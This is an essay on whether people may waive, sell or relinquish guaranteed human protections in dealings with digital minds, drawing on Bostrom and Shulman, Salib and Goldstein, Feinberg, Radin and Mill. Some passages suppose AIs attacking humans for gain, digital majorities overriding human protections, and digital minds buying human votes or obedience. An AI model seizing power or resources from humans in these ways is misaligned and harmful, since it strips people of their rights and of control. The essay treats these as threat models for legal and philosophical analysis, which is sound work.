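# Inalienability and whether individuals may give up guaranteed human protections in dealings with digital minds

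## The human floor and four trades that test it

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether an artificial intelligence (AI) or an emulated human brain, and that may have interests that matter morally. If many such minds come to exist, their claims to resources and political power could match or exceed those of humans. Some philosophers therefore suggest a human floor, a minimum of protections and resources that every human should keep however strong the competing claims become.

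A person might want to give up the protections the floor guarantees her in exchange for money or the chance to become a digital mind, or as a gift. A right is inalienable when its holder lacks the power to give it up or transfer it, even by free and informed consent. Whether the floor's protections should be inalienable depends partly on old arguments about slavery, consent and the sale of votes, and partly on what digital minds would be like as trading partners.

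### Why digital minds might have the stronger claims

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe two kinds of being that could have superhumanly strong claims. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A kilowatt-hour of electricity might do it a thousand times as much good as it does a human, but its headache would matter no more than an equally painful human headache. A super-patient has a higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more than equally strong human interests. Its headache would matter more than an equally painful human headache.

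Super-patients are more controversial than super-beneficiaries. Some philosophers hold that humans have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it, while others, such as Shelly Kagan, reply that the psychological capacities that give humans their status could exist to a superhuman degree. Shulman and Bostrom rest most of their case on super-beneficiaries, and this part of the case requires only that digital minds could have a moral status equal to ours.

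Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. One is that they might need less energy to live. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A mind running thousands of times faster than a human brain would also fit thousands of subjective years into one calendar year. Because software can be copied quickly, a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Other routes depend on what well-being is. More intense pleasures matter if well-being is pleasure, and preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy matter if it is getting what one wants. Because the routes are so varied, Shulman and Bostrom think it fairly safe to expect that at least one will open.

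The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar creature, the "utility monster", to object to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that most non-utilitarians face a similar problem because of ordinary public commitments. If digital minds have an equal claim to a tax-funded universal basic income and multiply quickly, an equal payment must fall below what keeps a human alive. A payment that aims at equal benefit does no better for humans, because the money goes to whoever lives most cheaply, buying a year of life for a digital mind instead of a day for a human. Voting has the same problem, since under one person, one vote, a digital supermajority would control public spending and property law.

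A separate argument for AI political claims does not depend on well-being. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's account of a person as someone capable of having a sense of justice and of forming and pursuing a conception of the good. They argue that an AI that feels nothing could in principle have both capacities, and would then be entitled to full political enfranchisement and to equal consideration when society distributes resources. They do not believe that current systems qualify. They also resist extending human rights unchanged to artificial persons, partly because such a person could split into any number of duplicates.

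### Three divisions of resources

If the claims of digital minds could be this strong, a share reserved for humans needs some justification. Shulman and Bostrom offer one by comparing three policies:

- (A) humans receive 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries receive 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans receive 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, likes (B) best. By that standard (C) is about 99.99% as good, because it diverts only one part in ten thousand of the resources. This assumes that well-being rises in proportion to resources, which is plausible when spare resources can always run another mind.

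The compromise is also attractive from the human side, because past some point further wealth adds little to a human life. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that (C) may be more than 90% as desirable as (A) from an ordinary human perspective, given how much wealth digital minds could create. If total wealth grew a millionfold, for example, humanity's 0.01% would be worth a hundred times all the wealth that exists today.

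Suppose the two sides are equally likely to prevail, so that (A) and (B) are equally likely. Each side can then expect about half of what it most wants, since it regards the other's preferred outcome as close to worthless. Under (C), the utilitarian is sure to get 99.99% and the ordinary human at least 90%, so both should prefer (C) before they know who will prevail. Shulman and Bostrom add that (C) hedges against moral error and respects the variety of moral views.

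However, the 90% figure is a judgement that depends on what humans want. Someone who wants a long, healthy and interesting life loses little under (C), but someone who wants humanity to steer the future loses nearly everything, because steering depends on relative power and 0.01% is a very small share.

### How high the floor might be

In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman very tentatively suggest more specific minimums, in decreasing order of how strong they think the case is. First, everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" paths of development. Second, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. Third, incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of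 all accessible natural resources and wealth, for example 10%, broadly distributed.

These amounts are far apart. A quadrillionth of the total for each of eight billion people adds up to 0.0008%, about a twelfth of what humans receive under (C). Ten per cent is 12,500 times as much as 0.0008%.

They also differ in kind, which matters more for trade. A fantastically good life is a standard of living, and someone who sold the means to it would fall below that standard. A quadrillionth of the universe looks like an ordinary asset, which an owner could divide, mortgage or sell. Control of 10% belongs to humanity as a group, so it is unclear whether any one person has a share to sell.

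Neither paper says whether people may trade these shares, and the few remarks that come close suggest different answers. Shulman and Bostrom describe one acceptable arrangement as preserving human property rights, and owners can usually sell their property. The 2023 proposal of a broad distribution suggests limiting sales, because free sale could leave the human 10% in very few hands. In a different context, Bostrom and Shulman consider that society might have to restrict individual AI systems from selling the valuable intellectual property they embody, so that developers still have a reason to invest in building them. They are thus open to limiting a sale because of its wider effects, but they do not apply this reasoning to human shares.

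### Overriding the floor and bargaining it away

A floor can fail in two ways. Others can override it, for example if a digital majority votes to repeal the basic income or seizes what humans own. The holder can also bargain it away.

The two papers focus on protections being overridden. Shulman and Bostrom think the greater challenge is finding an arrangement that stably keeps either humans or digital minds from "trampling the other" once both exist. They consider creating a supermajority of digital minds motivated to uphold human protections. Bostrom and Shulman add "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce a constitution or a treaty permanently.

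These defences do little against a sale. An enforcement system that stops anyone from taking a person's share without her consent has no ground to intervene when she agrees to sell it. If the law treats the sale as valid, the same system would hold her to it after she changed her mind, more reliably than any human court.

Super-beneficiaries are by definition beings that get more out of resources than humans do. This strengthens their claims to resources, which is why humans need a floor, but it also gives humans an incentive to sell what the floor guarantees. Sales become more likely because a trade benefits both sides when the buyer values the thing more than the seller does. A buyer who could run ten minds for a year on one month of a person's energy allowance can offer her far more than the allowance is worth to her.

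### Four trades

In each of the four imagined trades, the person is a competent adult who knows the terms and acts under no threat, so the main objections cannot simply be that someone tricked or forced her.

The simplest of the four trades is the sale of a guaranteed income. A thirty-year-old woman is entitled to a monthly income for life. An investment fund run by digital minds offers her twenty years of payments as a lump sum in exchange for all her future payments. She accepts and puts the money into a business, which fails when she is forty. The fund keeps collecting her income, and she has no further claim to support from anyone.

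In the vote sale, she sells political power. Suppose that humans keep a protected share of political control, such as a reserved chamber of the legislature, and that each adult has one vote in it. A group of digital minds pays her a large sum for permanent control of her vote. She keeps her income, home and liberty. But if enough of her neighbours also sell, the buyers will control the chamber, which also represents the humans who refused to sell.

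The service contract is a slavery contract with an unusually capable and perhaps benevolent master. She promises to obey a particular digital mind for the rest of her life. It will decide where she lives, what work she does and whom she sees, and she keeps no right to leave. In return, it promises to manage her life better than she could, and it pays her family a generous sum on the day she signs. She may well be happier as a result.

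In the upload bargain, a company offers to scan a woman's brain and run the resulting digital mind, called an upload, on fast hardware with a long guaranteed lifespan. The scan destroys her body. Beforehand she signs away the protections attached to her biological life, including her medical care, her claim to food and land, and her right not to be killed. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person can survive as an upload, much as one survives a coma. On that view she has exchanged one set of protections for another, but if they are wrong, she has agreed to die. The trade also fits awkwardly with their proposed minimum of a fantastically good life, which includes posthuman options. A society that honoured that minimum would have to offer her some such option without asking her to give up her protections.

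### Who can be on the other side of the deal in late 2026

Under current American law, no AI can be a party to any of these trades. As Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, AI systems are by default the property of the companies that create them and cannot make enforceable contracts. Anyone who makes a deal with an AI can break it without penalty, and if they keep it, the AI's owner can take the proceeds.

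Some state legislators want to make this position explicit. Utah's House Bill 249, enacted in 2024, forbids government bodies in the state to grant legal personhood to AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood and from owning property. Such measures keep an AI from signing as buyer, but a version of the income sale could still take place if a company bought someone's income stream on the advice of an AI it owns.

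Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs such as intentional damage, as corporations already can. They argue that these rights would make humans safer, whether or not AIs are conscious.

They present the argument as a game with schematic payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side receives 3,000. If both attack, each receives 1,000. A side that attacks while the other holds back receives 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does, so both attack and both end up worse off than under peace. A treaty against attacking would not help, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. But ordinary courts can enforce small commercial contracts one at a time. Suppose each completed deal brings each side 3. After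 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. Peace then becomes the best outcome for both, although each side must still expect the other to keep it.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same three rights. Workers who cannot keep what they earn have little reason to work hard or innovate, and the post extends this to AIs with goals of their own. It concedes that wealth would pass from humans to AIs and proposes taxing and redistributing it. That remedy is vulnerable to two of the four trades, because people who have sold their votes cannot insist on redistribution and those who have sold their future income do not receive it.

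If legislatures adopted the proposal, an AI could buy a human's guaranteed income in its own name, unless another rule forbade the sale. Buying a vote would be less straightforward. Salib and Goldstein take no firm view on political rights for AIs, and they point out that American courts enforce the contracts of non-citizens who cannot vote in federal elections. An AI that could make contracts but not vote could not take over a human's vote, but it might still pay her to vote a certain way.

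Salib and Goldstein's model also gives a reason for caution about selling the floor, though they do not draw it out. In the model, peace lasts only while humans have something that AIs want. They think human labour could meet this need for a long time, even once AIs are better at every task, because an AI short of computing power may prefer to pay humans for work that would otherwise use its chips. They accept that this could fail and leave humans with only their resources to offer. Trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources have changed hands. If people may sell their shares of the floor, those shares could be among the last things they have to trade.

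## What it means to waive, relinquish, sell or forfeit a right

The woman in the income sale could leave one month's guaranteed payment unclaimed, renounce the payments for good, sell them to the fund, give them to her brother, or lose them as a penalty for fraud. These cases differ in whether she can change her mind and in who ends up with the money. A rule about the human floor has to specify which it forbids.

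### Claims, powers, immunities and disabilities

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld noticed that lawyers use the word "right" for several different legal relations, and philosophers still use his terms to separate them. Four of the terms matter most here.

- A claim is a right that another person do something or refrain from it, and that person has a matching duty. Someone who lends a colleague $50 has a claim to repayment.
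- A power is the ability to change legal relations by choice. The owner of a bicycle has the power to sell it, and when she does, it becomes the buyer's.
- An immunity is freedom from someone else's power. The owner is immune to her neighbour's attempts to sell her bicycle, which stays hers whatever he signs.
- A disability is the lack of a power. A library user may take a novel home for three weeks but has no power to sell it.

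Hohfeld separated all of these from a mere liberty, which is the absence of a duty. Two drivers who see the same empty parking space are both at liberty to take it, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. The floor has to consist of claims. Liberties alone would protect humans very little, because digital minds would do nothing wrong by taking the resources first.

In these terms, the holder of an inalienable right has a disability, meaning that they lack the power to extinguish or transfer it. Law & Liberty's *What Use Is an "Inalienable" Right?* points out a similar restriction on property in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, where Mr Bennet can use his estate while he lives but has no power to leave it to his daughters.

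A legal disability, meaning the lack of a power to sell, is different from a duty not to sell. Suppose the law merely fines anyone who sells her guaranteed income. If a woman sells hers to a fund, she breaks the law, but the sale still takes effect and the fund collects her payments. If she lacks the power to sell, the sale has no effect and she keeps receiving the payments, so the fund has little reason to offer her money.

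### Rights that others can take and rights that holders can lose

Nobody may justly take away a right, even an alienable one. Law & Liberty gives the example of a chair maker who is free to sell or give away every chair in his factory, though a burglar who takes one still commits theft. "Inalienable" must therefore mean more than that the government cannot take a right away, which is how many people understand the word.

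Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, uses "indefeasible" for a right that others cannot take away without its holder's consent. He argues that the American founders used "inalienable" differently, for a right that its holder cannot give away even if she wants to. Most of the founders accepted that the state could limit these rights.

Whether a right can be taken away is separate from whether its holder can give it away. The law could protect a person's house against every seizure and still let her sell it. Conversely, Locke and Blackstone thought that nobody could give away the right to life but that a murderer could forfeit it. To forfeit a right is to lose it through one's own fault, whether or not one meant to. A negligent driver who loses his licence has not chosen to give it up, and nobody else acquires it.

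According to the online course notes *Inalienable Rights*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson found that "inalienable" is used in three ways. An inalienable right can be one that others cannot take from the holder, one that the holder cannot sell or trade away, or one that the holder cannot lose by any means, including forfeiture.

A contract can disguise the sale of a guaranteed protection as a forfeiture. A lender could advance a borrower a large sum on condition that she forfeits her guaranteed income to the lender if she misses a repayment. The contract might call this a penalty, but she would have agreed to it in advance, and the lender would get what a buyer would have bought. If the law denies people the power to sell a protection, it also has to deny them the power to agree to penalties of this kind, or lenders will easily get around it.

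Inalienability also makes violations easier to recognise. Law & Liberty argues that if people can sign away their liberty, nobody can tell whether a despot is violating it without tracing their past agreements. Those agreements are irrelevant if liberty is inalienable. Likewise, if a food allowance under the floor were alienable, a woman who stopped receiving it might have to prove that she had never signed it away.

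An emergency may justify infringing even a right that its holder cannot give up. Feinberg imagines a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin during a blizzard, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. The hiker is justified, but he owes the owner compensation, which suggests that the owner still had a right. Using Thomson's terms, Feinberg concludes that the hiker infringed the right without violating it, because violating a right means infringing it wrongly. By the same reasoning, a society might be justified in drawing on someone's share of the floor in a disaster, but it would then owe her compensation, even if she could never have sold that share.

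### Waiving a right that one cannot relinquish

Feinberg also separates discretionary rights from mandatory ones. A discretionary right to do something includes a right not to do it. Freedom of movement, for instance, lets a person go to Boston, go to Chicago, or stay at home. A mandatory right allows only one course, so it is also a duty. Children, for example, have both a right and a duty to attend school, an example Feinberg takes from the philosopher Martin Golding. Feinberg thinks mandatory rights make sense for children but are demeaning when others impose them on autonomous adults.

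If the right to life were mandatory, everyone would have a duty to stay alive, and no one could release others from their duty not to kill her. Feinberg thinks the founders are better understood as treating the right as discretionary. That raises the question of how a person can have discretion over a right she cannot give away.

His answer depends on the difference between waiving a right and relinquishing it. A landowner who invites a stranger onto her land waives her right to keep him out. She releases him from his duty to stay off but keeps the right and can use it against the next visitor. To relinquish a right is to give up the right itself. A man who gives away all his property and lives by begging has waived a great deal, but he may start acquiring property again tomorrow. If the law let him renounce the right to own property and he did so, he could still hold objects but could never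 own them.

Feinberg gives a similar example for liberty. A man locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for someone to bring food every morning at nine. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours to get out. He has lost his liberty for a day but still has a right to it, whereas a man who has sold himself into slavery has lost the right too.

Life seems harder to fit into this scheme, because nobody can give it up temporarily and then take it back. In an example that Don Scheid suggested to Feinberg, an imaginary community holds a rite each spring in which armed male volunteers hunt one another in a forest for an hour. Each has released the others from their duty not to kill him, and the duty returns when the hour ends. Feinberg contrasts this with a contract that lets another person kill the signer whenever he likes, in return for a large payment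 to someone else. The signer might live to old age, but only because the other party chose to spare her.

Feinberg calls the waiver made by the players in the forest a short-term renunciation because they cannot withdraw before the hour is up. In the weaker and more familiar kind of waiver, the person can change her mind at any point. For example, someone who writes a living will, which sets out in advance the treatment she would refuse, can later revoke it.

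A right to life can be inalienable and still be waived on a particular occasion. A patient who asks a doctor to let her die is making a choice that she has the right to make. She can withdraw the request until the doctor acts, and she cannot give the doctor a permission that would survive her change of mind. As Feinberg puts it, "It is my life that I alienate, not my right to life." He uses the argument to defend voluntary euthanasia, and it also bears on the upload bargain.

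The line between waiving and relinquishing a right becomes less clear as waivers get longer, and Feinberg calls the difference one of degree. An irrevocable waiver lasting an hour looks harmless in most settings, but one lasting sixty years is hard to tell apart from relinquishment. A society that wanted to let people waive guaranteed protections but not relinquish them would have to limit how long waivers last or guarantee a right to withdraw. Even a right to withdraw does little after an irreversible act. For example, a woman can't call off a brain scan after the company has scanned and destroyed her brain.

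### Prices, sales and gifts

Feinberg's distinctions concern what happens to the right and leave open whether its holder may charge for it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) supplied the standard framework for that question. It defines "entitlements" as the interests that the law favours when people's interests conflict, and describes three ways of protecting them. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it even to a willing buyer.

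The same house can be protected by a property rule, a liability rule or a rule of inalienability, depending on the situation. Its owner may sell it to a neighbour at an agreed price, the government may take it and pay compensation, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale the owner made while drunk.

The usual argument for a liability rule is that bargaining can fail. In an example from Calabresi and Melamed, 1,000 people each own a parcel of land that they value at $8,000, or $8 million in total. The 100,000 residents of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each for a park there, or $10 million in total. Everyone could gain from the sale. But if enough owners hold out for a larger share of the $2 million surplus, the price rises above what the town will pay and the sale falls through. A liability rule avoids this problem by allowing a forced purchase at an officially set price.

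This argument favours the digital minds when applied to the floor. Super-beneficiaries could put human resources to uses worth far more than any official price, so humans who refused to sell would look like holdouts blocking an enormous gain. Under a liability rule, the digital minds could buy all of them out without their agreement, and the floor would guarantee people only compensation for the protections they lost. The floor therefore needs at least the veto that a property rule gives each holder. Whether it also needs a rule against willing sales remains an open question.

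Calabresi and Melamed offer several reasons for such a rule. A sale may harm outsiders, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and the neighbours are too numerous to organise a payment to stop him. Outsiders may also suffer from knowing that someone has become a slave or a pauper, a harm that has no agreed measure. The seller may want protection from later temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, or others may judge that she is in no position to choose well. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that a ban on sales makes some people richer and others poorer, whatever its official purpose. A ban on the income sale would leave a woman worse off if she would have invested the lump sum successfully.

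They also connect inalienability to what a society chooses to provide. If it wants people to have education or bodily integrity whatever their own preferences, it has a reason to make those entitlements inalienable. If it only wants people to be richer, it can give them money to spend as they like. By this test, there is a stronger case for making Bostrom and Shulman's minimum standard of living inalienable than their minimum share of resources.

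Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, calls something market-inalienable if people may give it away but not sell it. Donated organs are a familiar example. She begins her argument for such rules by distinguishing fungible property, which money can replace without loss to the owner, from personal property, which has become part of how someone understands herself and lives her life. She thinks that a person's work, politics, relationships and moral commitments are even more closely bound up with her than personal property is. In her view, treating them as detachable objects with a price means adopting an inferior idea of a good human life.

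Radin argues mainly against a deliberately extreme figure, the universal commodifier, who believes people should be free to sell anything that someone will buy. On this view, every ban on sales reduces freedom. Radin answers that freedom also requires conditions in which people can develop properly, and that some limits on sales help maintain them. Her reply works only if one accepts this wider idea of freedom, and a defender of unrestricted sales may ask who decides what counts as proper development.

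Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only part of the floor. It applies most clearly to the service contract, in which a woman sells control over her work and relationships. It extends to the vote sale because Radin counts politics among the things integral to a person. It supports a ban on the income sale much less strongly, since money is the standard example of something fungible. Someone who wants to forbid that sale would have to appeal to what the income secures, such as food and a home. Radin also accepts that a partial market may be better than none where power is unequal.

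In her later *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, Radin (2017) criticises firms that use fine print to waive their customers' legal rights. She argues that some of those rights should be market-inalienable and stay permanently in the care of the political community. Fine print is a more ordinary danger than any of the four trades, because a person could lose part of the floor by accepting the terms of a routine service, without deciding to sell anything.

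Susan Rose-Ackerman, another American legal scholar, pointed out that the law can limit alienability by restricting who may sell, who may buy, or whether money may change hands. A society might let only people over thirty sell part of their guaranteed income, for example, or let people sell it only to other humans. The law sometimes permits sales but restricts gifts. A debtor close to bankruptcy may usually sell a car at a fair price but cannot safely give it to a friend, because the gift leaves less for his creditors.

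The law already contains many restrictions of these kinds. *Limited Inalienability Rules* (Porat and Sugarman, 2019) notes that people cannot sell their organs, that in most jurisdictions a surrogate mother may recover her costs but not charge a fee, and that people cannot reassign their entitlements to government benefits. If lawmakers treated the guaranteed income like other government benefits, the fund could not buy it.

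### Whether a right must include the power to waive it

If the law forbids a person to waive a protection, that protection might no longer be her right. This depends on what a right is, and philosophers have two main theories.

H. L. A. Hart defended the best-known modern form of the will theory, which holds that to have a right is to control someone else's duty. A person with full control can insist on the duty or waive it. If the other party breaches it, she can decide whether to sue and can give up the compensation she is owed. On the interest theory, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is the reason for another's duty. A newborn baby therefore has a right to care on this theory, although it controls nobody's duties.

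The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued in the 1970s that the will theory cannot explain rights that no one may give up. Suppose the law requires factory owners to put guards on dangerous machines but lets workers waive the requirement. Employers press workers to waive it, so the legislature removes that power. Most people would say that this strengthens the workers' right to safety. The will theory seems to imply that it abolishes the right, because the workers no longer control the duty. Similarly, if nobody can consent to enslavement, the will theory seems to imply that nobody has a right against it.

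Distinguishing between waiving a right on one occasion and relinquishing it permanently answers part of MacCormick's objection to the will theory. The theory requires control over a duty, and a person can have that control without the power to give it up forever. On Feinberg's account, the right to life is inalienable, but its holder can still waive it on a particular occasion. Similarly, if a woman could decline a guaranteed income in any month but never renounce it, the income would still be her right under the will theory. The objection still applies to mandatory protections, which the holder may not waive even once.

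A will theorist can reply that even these protections often leave the worker some control. A factory worker who could not excuse the missing guard may still choose, after an injury, whether to sue and whether to settle. This reply is weaker where only a public prosecutor can enforce the rule. There, the philosopher Hillel Steiner accepts the surprising conclusion that the right belongs to the officials who decide whether to enforce the duty, and that the worker merely benefits from the duty.

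Steiner's reply makes the will theory consistent, but it is a poor fit for the human floor. It would mean that a woman's unwaivable protection against enslavement belonged to the state. If digital minds later controlled the state, they would hold the right meant to protect her from them. The interest theory avoids this result because the protection remains hers as long as her interests are the reason for it.

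The interest theory does not settle whether someone should be allowed to trade away a guaranteed protection. If the protection exists for her benefit and selling it would benefit her more, her interests count in favour of letting her sell. The will theory gives a reason to respect her choice today, but a permanent sale would leave her with fewer choices later. Either theory can therefore be used to argue both sides, so the case for or against a particular waiver must rest on other grounds.

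### The four trades compared

Even once the terms are fixed, there is no single answer to whether the woman "may waive" her protections. One complication is that a sale or gift normally transfers a right to someone else. The income sale does this, since the fund receives the payments in her place. The upload bargain instead releases the company from its duty not to kill her, and the company does not acquire her right not to be killed.

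A person can charge for waiving a right without selling the right itself. Someone might pay a voter to stay at home during one election, and she would still have her vote at the next. A rule that only prevented her from parting with the right itself would not stop this payment, so lawmakers who object to such payments would need a separate rule.

The answers below assume that the floor's protections are discretionary and inalienable in Feinberg's sense. If they were only market-inalienable, people could also give them away permanently.

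| Trade | May she waive it for now? | May she relinquish it? | May she sell it? | May she give it away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income sale | Yes. She can leave one payment unclaimed and collect the next. | No. She would renounce all future payments, and nobody would receive them in her place. | No. The fund would collect her payments for life. | In part. She can give away money after it arrives, but not her claim to future payments. |
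| Vote sale | Yes, unless voting is compulsory. She can stay at home for one election. | No. She would remove herself from the electoral roll for good. | No. The buyers would control her vote permanently. | No. She would give a digital mind the same permanent control without payment. |
| Service contract | Yes. She can follow the digital mind's instructions for as long as she wishes. | No. She would lose her right to leave. | No. Paying her family does not give her the power to bind herself for life. | No. An unpaid promise of lifelong obedience would also remove her right to leave. |
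| Upload bargain | Yes, if she can withdraw until the scan begins. After that, withdrawal is impossible. | No. The company could scan her even if she had changed her mind. | It depends. Revocable consent in return for an upload is a paid waiver, but an irrevocable sale of her protections is not allowed. | It depends. She can volunteer for an unpaid scan if she can still withdraw, but she cannot give the company a permanent permission. |

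## Selling oneself into permanent service

A lifelong promise to obey a digital mind has no legal force if the right to direct one's own life is inalienable. But competent adults bind themselves in many other ways, such as taking out mortgages or joining the army, and a few philosophers think they should be free to make this promise too.

### The case for enforcing the contract

In *Voluntary Slavery*, Frederick (2014) points out that under a slavery contract, only the master can release the servant, and he may also use force to make her obey. An employee also agrees to follow instructions, but only about the job and during working hours. If she walks out, she may owe her employer compensation, but he cannot force her to return.

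Robert Nozick is the best-known philosopher to have accepted such contracts. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he asked whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery and answered, "I believe that it would." He gave no argument there, but elsewhere in the book he held that a person may do anything to himself, or let someone else do it, unless he has an obligation to a third party not to. If that is right, consent is enough to make slavery permissible.

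Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, argues that a person who owns his liberty must be free to sell it, because someone who cannot sell a thing to that extent does not really own it. Block imagines a poor man whose child will die without a treatment that costs $1 million. A rich man who has long wanted a slave offers the father that sum to become his slave. The father cares more about his child's life than about his own freedom and wants to accept. But if no court will enforce the contract, he could run away at any time, so the rich man does not pay.

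Block's argument from ownership proves less than he wants. Ownership combines several claims and powers, and a person can hold most of them without the power to sell. A defender of inalienability can agree that a woman who cannot sell herself does not fully own herself, and add that nobody should own a person so completely. The case of the sick child is harder to answer, because a rule meant to protect the father deprives him of what he values most.

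In *A liberal argument for slavery*, Kershnar (2003) assumes that a person may waive the right not to be enslaved and the right not to give out a benefit, and infers that voluntarily waiving both together violates nobody's rights. Since liberals presume that people should be free to make contracts, he concludes that the law ought to permit slavery contracts. He accepts that these contracts may have undesirable consequences but thinks that a liberal cannot ban them for that reason alone. He suggests, for example, that a criminal offender might agree to enslavement in place of a harsh punishment.

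Kershnar's argument depends on what "waivable" means. In Feinberg's terms, a woman who obeys a digital mind from day to day waives her right to direct her own life, but one who signs the service contract relinquishes it. Kershnar therefore must assume that people can relinquish the right not to be enslaved, which his opponents deny.

There is also an economic case for allowing such contracts. A factory owner can rent out, mortgage or sell the factory, but a worker can only rent herself out. In *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, Ellerman (2024) opposes slavery contracts but quotes several economists on this restriction. Frank Knight, a founder of the Chicago school of economics, thought that being able to make enforceable long-term contracts would give workers more security, of the kind a slave has. Ellerman adds that the standard argument for the efficiency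 of competitive markets assumes a market for every good at every future date. Those goods include labour forty years from now, so a ban on selling it in advance prevents some gains from trade.

Philmore (1982) complains that the state denies workers the "maximum of security" they could get by selling all their future labour at once. The article is a spoof that Ellerman published under a pseudonym to show how weak the usual objections to Nozick were.

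The possible gains would be much larger if the buyer were a very rich digital mind. Suppose it values a woman's obedience at $1 million a year and she has fifty years to live. If the contract binds her for life, the buyer could pay up to $50 million upfront, leaving interest aside. If she may leave whenever she likes and the buyer expects her to stay for five years, it will pay at most $5 million upfront. The difference might matter little to the buyer, but it could transform her whole family's lives.

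Most of this gain is possible without removing her right to leave. The digital mind could pay her family $1 million for each year she stays, which would add up to the whole $50 million after fifty years. A permanent contract mainly lets them have the money at the start, which matters most in an emergency like the one Block describes. A human floor that included medical care would pay for the child's treatment. It would also weaken Knight's point about security, because a woman with a guaranteed income does not need a master to keep her out of poverty. With a good floor, people would mostly sell themselves for things beyond their basic needs, such as a fortune for their children.

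### Rousseau on giving up moral agency

Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that to renounce one's liberty is to renounce one's humanity, including its rights and even its duties. Barnett cites the passage alongside his own argument in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights* (1986). Rousseau reasons roughly that if a person gives up all control of his will, he no longer chooses his actions. He is therefore not responsible for them, and someone who is responsible for nothing cannot have duties. A slavery contract is meant to create a duty to obey, but it would destroy the moral agent who was supposed to owe that duty.

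In a post for OUPblog, Frederick replies that Rousseau confuses two kinds of freedom, the right to direct one's own actions and free will. A man who contracts to obey a woman gives up that right, but he still decides each time whether to obey, and he deserves praise or blame for his choice. History supports Frederick, since every society that practised slavery held slaves responsible for their crimes and punished them, as he notes in *Voluntary Slavery*.

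Rousseau also argued that the bargain gives the slave nothing, because an absolute master owns whatever the slave owns and can take back the price. Block answers that, before the slavery begins, the buyer can pay a third party, such as the child's doctor or, in the service contract, the woman's family. Frederick adds that a contract can exist even when one side has nothing left to do. If a customer pays a courier in advance, the customer owes nothing more, but the courier still has to deliver the parcel.

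Barnett develops a narrower version of Rousseau's worry. Suppose Anna has promised to obey all of Ben's commands, and Ben orders her to injure Carl. If the promise is binding, she wrongs Ben by refusing and wrongs Carl by obeying. Barnett thinks genuine rights cannot conflict in this way, so the promise must be invalid.

Block and Frederick avoid the problem by limiting the contract to lawful commands. Anna never had a right to injure Carl, so she could not sell that right to Ben. This is a good answer, but it means that Anna has to judge whether each order is lawful before she obeys it, so she has not handed over her judgement.

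Rousseau's argument therefore works against absolute obedience but has little force against a lifelong promise to follow lawful orders. John Locke similarly held that nobody could consent to give a master absolute power over their life, but he accepted that people could sell themselves into what he called "drudgery", in which the master's power was limited. A benevolent digital mind that promised never to harm its servant would be offering drudgery in Locke's sense.

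### Mill on the freedom to give up freedom

John Stuart Mill discussed selling oneself into slavery in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), which applies the book's principles to particular cases. *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (Pérez Salazar, 2021) recounts Mill's observation that most civilised countries treated an agreement to become a slave as "null and void", for a reason he thought obvious.

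Mill believed that society should normally leave people's choices alone, partly because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who stays in a hard job provides new evidence of this every day, but a slave does not, because he cannot leave. In the passage that Sneddon quotes, Mill says that the slave's position has lost the presumption in its favour that "voluntarily remaining in it" would provide. A man who sells himself also defeats the purpose of letting him run his own life. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free". Sneddon reports that the philosopher Gerald Dworkin reads the ban on selling oneself into slavery as a way to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices.

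One difficulty is that every binding agreement limits future choices. Mill recognised this and thought that his reasons applied well beyond slavery. Barnett quotes his suggestion that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from all contracts "except those that relate to money or money's worth". On this view, a borrower must repay a loan even if she regrets it, but someone who has promised her companionship or obedience should usually have some way out.

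Military enlistment is a harder case for Mill, because a recruit cannot resign at will and desertion is a crime. Block argues that anyone who accepts enlistment on these terms must also accept that people can sell control over their bodies, since volunteers know the penalties and take the pay. One answer is that desertion can endanger others. Barnett makes a similar exception for an airline pilot who tries to parachute out mid-flight. The passengers may restrain him, but if he lands safely before the end of the route, nobody should force him to fly the rest of it.

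The danger to others justifies making a soldier stay at a post under attack. It is a much weaker reason to stop an army clerk from resigning in peacetime, yet armies do that too. Either the law goes further than Mill's argument allows, or a few years of compulsory service are tolerable when the term is fixed and the commander answers to a public authority. Neither conclusion supports a private contract for lifelong service.

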